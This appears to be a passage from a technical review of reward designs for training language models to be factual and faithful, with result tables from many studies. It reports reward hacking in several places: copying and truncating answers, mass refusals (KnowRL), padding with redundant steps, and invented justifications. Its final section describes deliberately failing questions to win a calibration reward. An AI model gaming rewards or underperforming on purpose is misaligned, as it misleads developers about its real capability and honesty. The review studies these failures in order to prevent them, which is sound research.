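| Reward | Supported claims in biographies (FActScore) | Recall on LongWiki | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
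| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness score only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness score alone produced the most accurate biographies, but recall on encyclopedia-style questions fell by almost half. Combining the two kept about two thirds of the gain in accuracy and lost no recall.

All searching happens before training, so calculating the rewards takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The preparation takes about 20 hours, but its results can be reused in several training runs. However, the checklist contains only facts that the starting model wrote and Wikipedia supports, so other correct facts don't count toward coverage.

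*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a real customer-support service. Human operators' replies supplied the facts that the model's answers should cover, but a quarter of the operators' claims lacked full support in the knowledge base and records available to the model, often because the operator could see customer records that the model could not. The researchers therefore tested rewards with and without those claims. They measured precision against what the model had retrieved.

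| Reward | Text answers flagged for hallucination | Customer's need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified operator claims | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision and coverage of all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Every change that reduced hallucination also made the model address the customer's need less often. The final reward reduced this conflict. Its core is $p(0.3 + 0.7c)$, where $p$ is precision and $c$ is coverage, so a fully supported answer earns 0.3 even if it covers none of the operator's claims. With further penalties, including some for mistakes professional reviewers had identified, the flagged share fell to 8.6% and the model addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of cases. A model trained to imitate filtered GPT-5.5 answers had a flagged share of 13.6% and addressed the need in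 80.4% of cases.

This experiment also has human checks, which the others lack. In a live trial, reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the final model's conversations and 3.1% of the imitation-trained model's. Claim verification accounts for only part of the improvement, because the penalties for particular mistakes also made a large difference.

### Five methods that did not fully reproduce

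Amatya and colleagues retrained FactGRPO and four other methods. They first followed each paper's setup as closely as they could, and in some cases also tested the original developers' released models.

| Method | What training rewards | What the reproduction found |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Preference pairs, ranked by share of supported claims for factual requests | The factual gain held up, but the win rate for helpfulness was 37.7% instead of 51.2% |
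| FactAlign | Whole answers and single sentences that SAFE rates well | The released model gained 2.7 points, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Right short answers (+2) and refusals (+1), with −1 for wrong answers | The published gain on SimpleQA appeared, but came from refusing |
| FactGRPO | The three-term formula | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two benchmarks, instead of 21.2 and 19.5 |
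| FAITH | Short answers, depending on whether the model seems to know the fact | The average gain was 0.3 points instead of 1.2, and the model almost never refused |

KnowRL's score on SimpleQA rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published improvement, but the score counts only the questions the model answered. The trained model refused 93% of 500 questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward helps to explain the refusals. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, while a refusal always gets 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is above two thirds.

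Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them on the same two sets of short questions and two sets of long-answer prompts. None of the methods substantially improved on the starting model. Two gains were statistically significant, both after removing irrelevant claims. FAITH's biographies became more precise because they had shrunk to a few words and contained only 0.4 supported claims on average. FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies rose by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the number of correct claims the score expected was changed slightly.

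This is weak evidence against FactGRPO's original result. The reproduction ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model. The reward hardly rose. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 18 points below the starting model's, but almost all of that drop occurred in supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. All five methods on the common benchmark used small adapters, and the researchers trained each method only once.

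They also found that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and that the reward rose with the number of such claims. This confirms that the formula can reward padding, as in the example of answer D, but it doesn't show that training caused the padding. Other methods that wrote long answers had rates of up to 46%, and the relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the starting model's biographies, compared with 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. The filter was also too strict. Two people checked a sample of its labels, and on the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

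When the two people in the same check agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so hallucination rates based on VeriScore are probably too high. In training, these errors penalise true details as if they were invented, which could encourage the vague answers that Chen, Asai and colleagues saw. The choice of evidence matters even more, since checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers.

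The reproduction did not include the binary reward. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested that reward as a baseline for its own method, along with a VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance. The paper measured results with an F1 score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
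|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two Qwen models on which the binary reward had originally worked well. The difference in metrics can't easily explain this discrepancy. If a good biography should contain 20 correct claims, the original change from 30.0 claims to 13.6 would raise the F1 score from about 35 to 51, but Luo and colleagues measured a change only from 39.9 to 40.1 on biographies with Qwen3-8B. Their training may have differed in length, prompts or KL penalty, any of which could matter for a reward that relies heavily on the penalty to keep answers informative.

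## Rewards that check an answer against its own source

A reward that checks an answer only against its own source measures faithfulness directly, so it would penalise summary A's 1887 date even if a web page confirmed the date. It also takes little compute, because the evidence is already in the prompt and a small entailment checker can process it. Its main weakness is that sentences that copy the source or say almost nothing are the easiest to support.

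### Entailment rewards for summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward was an entailment checker's log-probability that the article implies the summary. A KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, a model trained on the BBC's own summaries.

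| | Starting model | Weak KL penalty | Strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the checker passed | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Summaries people found supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Summaries people found salient | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Overlap with the BBC's summary (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

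The two trained versions also used different sampling temperatures, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference between them.

The checker was much more lenient than the human raters, who had to answer "no" for any slight flaw. But training raised both scores by about the same amount, 31 points from the checker and 29 from the raters. The policy had therefore become more faithful, not just better at passing the checker's test.

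The effect on informativeness is less clear. The trained summaries were shorter, took more of their words from the article and overlapped less with the BBC's summaries. But people found only 23.6% of the BBC's summaries fully supported, so a model that stops inventing details will overlap less with them even if it loses nothing useful. The raters also found the trained summaries more salient and more concise. Only the automatic measures suggest a loss, and a one-sentence summary has little room to omit things.

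### How copying raises the reward

Longer answers leave more room for such losses. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a version of MiniCheck found supported. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and authored otherwise. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and authored sentences that pass the checker, the reward is

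$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences and 4.2% of the copied sentences in Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. With the resulting acceptance rates, $s_a = 0.847$ and $s_c = 0.958$, the reward is $0.847 + 0.111\rho$, where $\rho$ is the copied share. Raising that share from 40% to 80% would increase the reward from 0.891 to 0.936 without making the model's own sentences any more reliable. Even a gain of this size can steer GRPO when the answers in a group are otherwise alike.

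The checker has some reason to favour copying, since copied sentences contain fewer errors. Among 131,087 sentences from an existing dataset, human labels marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. But copying doesn't teach a model to support what it writes itself, and it can make the answers much less useful.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it. For example, if the question is about a song, a sentence saying that the song was released is empty. The last column gives how many of the known correct answers appear in the text.

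| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

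Under plain GRPO, the model nearly reached the maximum reward by cutting its answers to one or two short, mostly copied sentences. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. The copy penalty lowered the reward in proportion to the copied words. It reduced copying to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions, presumably because the checker rarely rejects the claim that the passages don't contain the answer.

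A stronger KL penalty would not have solved the problem, because it would shrink the shortcuts and the genuine improvement together.

### Credit for single sentences

GRPO adds to the problem by giving every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Pham and colleagues applied its formula to answers from untrained models. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, the advantage was positive for 72.0% of the copied sentences, 75.5% of those that were authored, informative and supported, and even 58.8% of the empty ones.

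Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the question alone supports it, or if the checker's probability of support $p$ is 0.5 or lower. Any other sentence earns

$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This gives a credit of 0.26 when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.85 when $p$ is 0.9. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group, whichever answers they come from.

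Suppose a group has two three-sentence answers. Both contain two good sentences, which the checker scores with full confidence. The third sentence is copied in one answer and gives an unsupported date in the other. The ordinary reward is 1 for the answer with the copied sentence and 2/3 for the answer with the unsupported date.

| Sentence | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Good sentences in the first answer | +1 | +0.71 |
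| Copied sentence in the first answer | +1 | −1.41 |
| Good sentences in the second answer | −1 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported date in the second answer | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO discourages two good sentences because they appear beside a bad one. ASC separates the good sentences from the bad one, but it penalizes an accurate quotation as much as a fabrication, so it would be a poor choice for a legal or medical tool whose users want the exact wording.

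Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. In all 20 cases, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences (by a median of 38%) and increased the number of supported ones (by a median of 46%). They used Gemma-4-31B to judge errors and a different version of MiniCheck to count supported sentences, so neither measure used the checker that supplied the reward.

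ASC has little advantage if judged by error rate alone. The other methods cut the error rate by a median of 31% to 36%, and on Qwen3.5-9B the copy penalty cut it further than ASC did. But the model trained with the copy penalty refused 80% of questions, averaged over the five datasets. The ASC version refused 0.2% and wrote 3.0 supported sentences of its own per answer, up from 2.2 before training.

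Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found it to be smaller. On 250 questions, they marked 33.2% of sentences from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B as unsupported and 24.8% of those from the ASC version, a drop of a quarter. In 75 paired comparisons, they preferred ASC's answers in 22 and the untrained models' in 12, with the rest tied, but a difference that small could be chance.

Models trained with ASC refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.

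### Right answers with unsupported reasons

A model can also become less faithful when nothing in its reward refers to the source. *MedAgent-R1* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts, list the relevant evidence with citations, and answer a question. One version earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that were uncited or not supported by their cited source rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

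The reward used no preference judge, so nothing in it favoured fluency, detail or a confident tone. The model could often answer from memory and then add a justification that looked like evidence. In an illustration from the paper, a model recommends the right heart drug but says it reduces cardiac events by 38%, when the trial it cites found 14%. The researchers call this pattern "confident hallucination", although they measured unsupported claims and not how confidently the model phrased them.

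Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the search results with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 5 points for the model trained only on answers and by 17 points for a model that also had to support its claims. The second model evidently relied much more on the search results.

The reward for that second model works like a gate:

$$R = a \times g + 0.5f + 0.2v - 0.1n$$

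Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate $g$ is 1 only if every claim has an entailment score above 0.7 from a source it cites. If $g$ is 1, $f$ is the average entailment score; otherwise $f$ is −0.5. The last two terms encourage relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones.

Suppose a correct answer has ten claims, nine scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.4. The average is 0.895, but the low-scoring claim closes the gate. Leaving out the search terms, the answer receives a reward of −0.25, compared with 1.475 if that claim were removed. Even a wrong answer would receive 0.475 if all its claims scored 0.95, so the policy no longer benefits from supporting a correct answer with invented claims.

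| | Answer accuracy | Fabricated or unsupported citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The version without a gate still had the $f$ term, but a correct answer kept full credit regardless of its claims. The $f$ term alone brought the rate below its starting level, and adding the gate cut the remaining rate by more than half.

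A hard gate could encourage short lists of evidence. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, a list of five good claims passes 77% of the time and a list of ten only 60%. The gate does not seem to have had that effect here, since the F1 score for overlap between the lists and the evidence physicians thought necessary rose from 65.1 to 82.6.

The increase in unsupported claims would have been easy to miss. GPT-5.5 graded the models on five qualities, each out of five:

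| Quality | Before reinforcement learning | Right answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

Training on right answers improved three qualities by a total of 1.68 points and worsened the other two by 0.53, so the average rose. A developer who saw only the average would have concluded that the model had improved in general.

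### Checking the reasoning step by step

To check a model's reasoning as well as its answer, two methods use the small detector HHEM to compare each sentence with the source. (A step counts as faithful if the source supports it, which is a separate matter from whether the written reasoning is what really produced the answer.)

The earlier method is FSPO, from Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, a paper also known as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. It gives a sentence +1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The average of these scores becomes part of the answer's reward. FSPO then changes the sign of the advantage for sentences that don't match the answer they appear in:

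| Sentence | In an answer with advantage +1 | In an answer with advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the evidence | +1 | +1 |
| Neither implied nor contradicted | +1 | −1 |
| Contradicted by the evidence | −1 | −1 |

Under this rule, an invented construction date in a good answer would still be reinforced, because the article doesn't contradict it. The date would slightly lower the answer's average score, but this is a weak deterrent. FSPO is deliberately lenient towards sentences that the source neither supports nor contradicts, because reasoning contains many harmless ones, such as "Wait".

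FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on three hallucination benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, for example, its share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. But these benchmarks test whether a model knows or recognises the truth, so they provide little evidence of how faithful it is to a document.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared FSPO with their own method, FaithRL, on questions that come with a source text. If the final answer is right, FaithRL gives each sentence in the reasoning +1 if the source supports it and −1 otherwise. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. The invented date would therefore count against the policy even if the final answer were correct.

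When the detector rejects a sentence, FaithRL also keeps everything before it and has the model write a new continuation. Both versions go into the GRPO group. If the original scores 0.2 and the new version 0.8, the shared opening receives the average, 0.5, and the two continuations differ from it by −0.3 and +0.3. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the part where the reasoning went wrong.

The table shows averages over five question sets, with a language model judging whether the source supported each answer.

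| Training | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B: faithful answers | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B: accuracy (F1) | Qwen3 1.7B: faithful answers | Qwen3 1.7B: accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| GRPO on right answers | 77.3% | 38.7 | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 | 90.2% | 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 | 91.5% | 73.7 |

FSPO slightly improved the weaker model's faithfulness and barely improved the stronger model's. FaithRL improved both more, but most of the gain seems to come from the second attempts. Without them, the weaker model gave faithful answers only 67.2% of the time, about as often as before training.

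Scoring each sentence led to its own form of reward hacking, in which the policy wrote correct steps that added nothing because each one earned a point. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract points when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and subtract more each time the policy repeats the same statement. Removing this penalty lowered the weaker model's faithfulness by about two points.

The results for ordinary GRPO only partly agree with those from *MedAgent-R1*. On one question set, the weaker model's reasoning became less faithful during training while its answers became more faithful. The stronger model's answers became less faithful on average.

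*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer counter-evidence. In its method, CRAFT, the policy receives a fixed set of documents and must produce a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. Fixed rules reward the right format, documents and answer. A judge then makes four yes-or-no checks, including whether the cited documents support the main claims.

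With the full reward, the judge found 83.9% of a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs faithful on the hardest of three question sets, up from 58.5%. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.1%. But without the judge's part of the reward, faithfulness still reached 82.0%. Across all the comparable tests, the judge's reward added an average of only 1.9 points.

Much of the remaining gain could come from the reward for citing the right documents, which checks grounding and requires labelled examples. In another version, the model wrote only its reasoning and an answer, and was rewarded only for format and correctness. Its faithfulness rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on the hardest set and from 86.7% to 91.3% on another, but fell from 93.7% to 93.0% on the third.

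Rewarding only right answers therefore doesn't always make a model less faithful. This may be because CRAFT's questions require facts from several documents, so reading them carefully is the best way to earn the reward, whereas a medical model can more easily answer from memory. The studies also measure faithfulness differently, so this explanation is a guess. CRAFT used the same judge for training and evaluation, although people agreed with 93% of its verdicts on 500 outputs from the hardest set.

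### Why precision needs coverage

Precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, doesn't measure what the answer leaves out. Suppose the footbridge article has three main facts: the council voted to close the bridge, an inspection found rust in two supports, and there is no date for repairs. Coverage, or recall, is the share of these facts that a summary states. The F1 score combines precision and coverage.

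| Summary | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council voted to close the bridge." | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Summary A, with the invented date | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Summary B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Precision gives the first summary and summary B the same score. The F1 score separates them, but it also ranks summary A above the first summary, even though only A contains invented information. A developer who wants strict faithfulness would have to give coverage less weight or score it only for answers that pass the faithfulness check.

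Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts that matter, and most open-ended tasks don't have one. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can derive such a list for each decision a team made in a race. Six models explained these decisions in three languages.

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but stated only 46% of the relevant facts and came last by F1 score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 0.82, but came first because it covered 84% of them. Grok-4.3's lead in precision was narrow, with GPT-5.5 only 0.001 behind. In English, grok-4.3 covered 84% of the facts and had the best F1 score of the six models, so its low coverage in Portuguese is not a fixed trait of the model.

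Asking for more detail did not reliably increase coverage. When the prompt told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%, and only two models improved. Most of this fall came from grok-4.3, which dropped from 84% to 27%. A drop this large is somewhat suspect because Santillana reports that some earlier runs counted failed extractions as zero, although he rescored those runs.

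Even a complete list of expected facts doesn't catch every invented claim. The checker covered only certain types of claim, such as pit stops and finishing positions. One model named a driver who did not appear in the data and credited him with a swing in the title fight. It still scored perfect precision because the checker had no category for either claim.

Santillana tested finished models and did not train any against an F1 reward. But a policy that optimises precision alone can produce short answers, like the 14-word answers on ASQA. When no list of facts exists, ASC's count of supported sentences is a rough substitute for coverage, though it would not measure whether those sentences were the important ones.

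### Summaries that serve as memory

A summary can also be a model's only record of a long document or conversation. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep such a record. The model rewrites its summary within a fixed length after each new passage or turn, and another model later has to rely on it.

The obvious reward is usefulness, or how well the summary predicts what the other model will need to know. On its own, this reward encourages a model to make things up. A model describing a user's preferences could guess what such users typically want, and a good guess would score as well as something the user had actually said.

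MaxIM therefore adds a reward for consistency with the previous summary and the new text, which together form the history $h$. For a summary of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log q(\text{token}_i \mid h) - \log q(\text{token}_i \mid \text{no history})\Big]$$

where $q$ is the probability that a separate model gives each token, taking the earlier tokens of the summary into account. A detail earns credit if the history makes it more likely. This is weaker than entailment, because an article about a rusty footbridge also makes a nineteenth-century date more likely without stating one.

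GPT-4.1 split the final summaries into claims and checked each claim against the source. In the conversation test, the summaries tracked a simulated user's goals, preferences and mood. "Usefulness only" in the table means a reward for usefulness and task success, without the consistency term.

| | Scientific papers: supported | Scientific papers: contradicted | Scientific papers: supported claims per summary | Conversations: supported | Conversations: contradicted | Conversations: supported claims per summary |
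|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.0% | 0.5% | 33.0 | 84.4% | 11.0% | 18.7 |
| Usefulness only | 98.4% | 0.6% | 49.9 | 89.8% | 6.5% | 22.0 |
| MaxIM | 97.5% | 1.1% | 54.0 | 91.8% | 4.3% | 40.3 |

In summaries of conversations, training more than doubled the number of supported claims. Judging from the rounded averages, each summary had about 3.5 unsupported claims both before and after training, so the percentages improved mainly because the summaries added correct material. For scientific papers, where almost every claim was already supported, the summaries became much fuller but slightly less faithful.

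The conversation test also shows a judge favouring a less faithful summary. GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's summaries with those from the untrained model. It rated the summaries more useful in 79.8% of cases for the model trained only on task success, and in 73.8% for MaxIM. But the model trained only on task success contradicted the source more often, in 7.0% of its claims. An assistant using its summaries received satisfaction ratings 0.30 points lower, out of ten, than an assistant with no summary, while one using MaxIM's summaries scored 0.05 points higher. GPT-4.1 also gave these ratings, so they are not human judgments, but they suggest that speculative summaries can look more useful than they are.

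### How much of this applies to dialogue

Jeong and colleagues checked the notes about the user for support, not the assistant's replies. The other experiments in this group are even further from ordinary conversation, since most involve single questions. Nie and colleagues state that their evidence doesn't establish whether FaithRL works for dialogue. *MedAgent-R1* did include medical consultations, where the full reward raised the safety score by 13.2 points compared with training on right answers alone. But that score measures safety, and a safe reply can still contain unsupported claims.

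The customer-support experiment by Stoianov and colleagues is still the best available evidence, although its final reward combined the check against retrieved material with several other terms.

Some of the methods would also need changes to work for dialogue. Like VISTA, a reward for dialogue would have to specify which earlier turns count as evidence. ASC would treat a reply that confirms what the user has just said as empty, since the user's message alone supports it. But if a customer gives her address and asks the chatbot to confirm it, the chatbot should repeat the address.

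## Rewards for admitting uncertainty, and signals from inside the model

When someone asks a model for a date it hasn't learned, it can guess or answer "I don't know." Most benchmarks score that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points higher on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that evaluating models for accuracy helps hallucination persist, because developers choose models and training methods by their scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA's factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters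 wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

Penalising errors removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) Answering then gains 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%.

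Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Their published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
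| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Its score would still fall on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. With a 1-point penalty per error, the check improved all four scores.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. The four models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

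Gemma 27B also used its confidence imperfectly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). When given no threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers set a threshold, it gave too little weight to its confidence.

### Three grades instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built such a penalty into GRPO. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The paper compared this with a two-way reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

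If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the two-way reward gives them all the same score, so the policy learns nothing from it. Under the three-way reward, the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. A group of $G$ answers with $r$ right and $w$ wrong has an average reward of $(r-w)/G$. An abstention scores 0, which is above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The policy therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

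The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, only one of which the researchers used for training.

| Model and reward | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | From memory: abstained | With retrieved text: right | With retrieved text: wrong | With retrieved text: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
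| Llama, two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, and when the models answered from memory, it also made them give more wrong answers than before training. The three-way reward led to 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. With retrieved text, Llama still gave more right answers than before training, so it had not just learned to abstain.

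The value of an abstention determines how cautious the policy becomes. Wei and colleagues tried three values on one question set, using Llama with retrieved text:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Right minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

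They recommend a value of 0, which gives the best result when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If an error does three times as much harm, as it might in medicine, a value of +0.5 is better.

They also tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model did not know. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and counted it as unknown if none was right. This did not improve on the plain three-way reward. They suspect that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model's knowledge changed.

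*KARL* (2026) estimates the model's knowledge from its current group of answers instead of using a fixed list. The first stage of training explores that knowledge while avoiding an "abstention trap", presumably a policy that abstains so often that it stops finding right answers. The second stage turns the remaining wrong answers into abstentions. The paper reports far fewer hallucinations with accuracy still high, including on questions unlike those used in training.

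### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of making an all-or-nothing choice, a model can answer and state how sure it is. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the highest expected score for an honest probability. The best-known one, the Brier score, uses the squared error. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a reward from earlier work that combines it with a point for being right. If the model states confidence $c$, it earns

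$$1-(1-c)^2 \text{ if right}, \qquad -c^2 \text{ if wrong}$$

When the true probability of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $c$ equals $p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.36. Stating 30% or 90% earns 0.27, and stating 100% earns 0.20. The average reward for stating the true probability, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model is also rewarded for improving its answers.

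This reward is closely related to the error penalties above. Suppose an examiner picks the threshold $t$ at random, favouring low values with density $2(1-t)$, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above $t$. Its average score is then

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2 \text{ if wrong}$$

which is the same reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

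### Failing on purpose

Without the point for being right, the reward is $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success earns −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible score, because the model has correctly predicted that it would fail. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on this reward, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset.

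Keeping the point for being right but doubling the weight of the Brier term creates a subtler problem. An honest attempt earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model gains by attempting easy questions and giving up on hard ones. The table shows accuracy on questions after the researchers randomly removed two of the source passages.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
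|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers plus Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers plus Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

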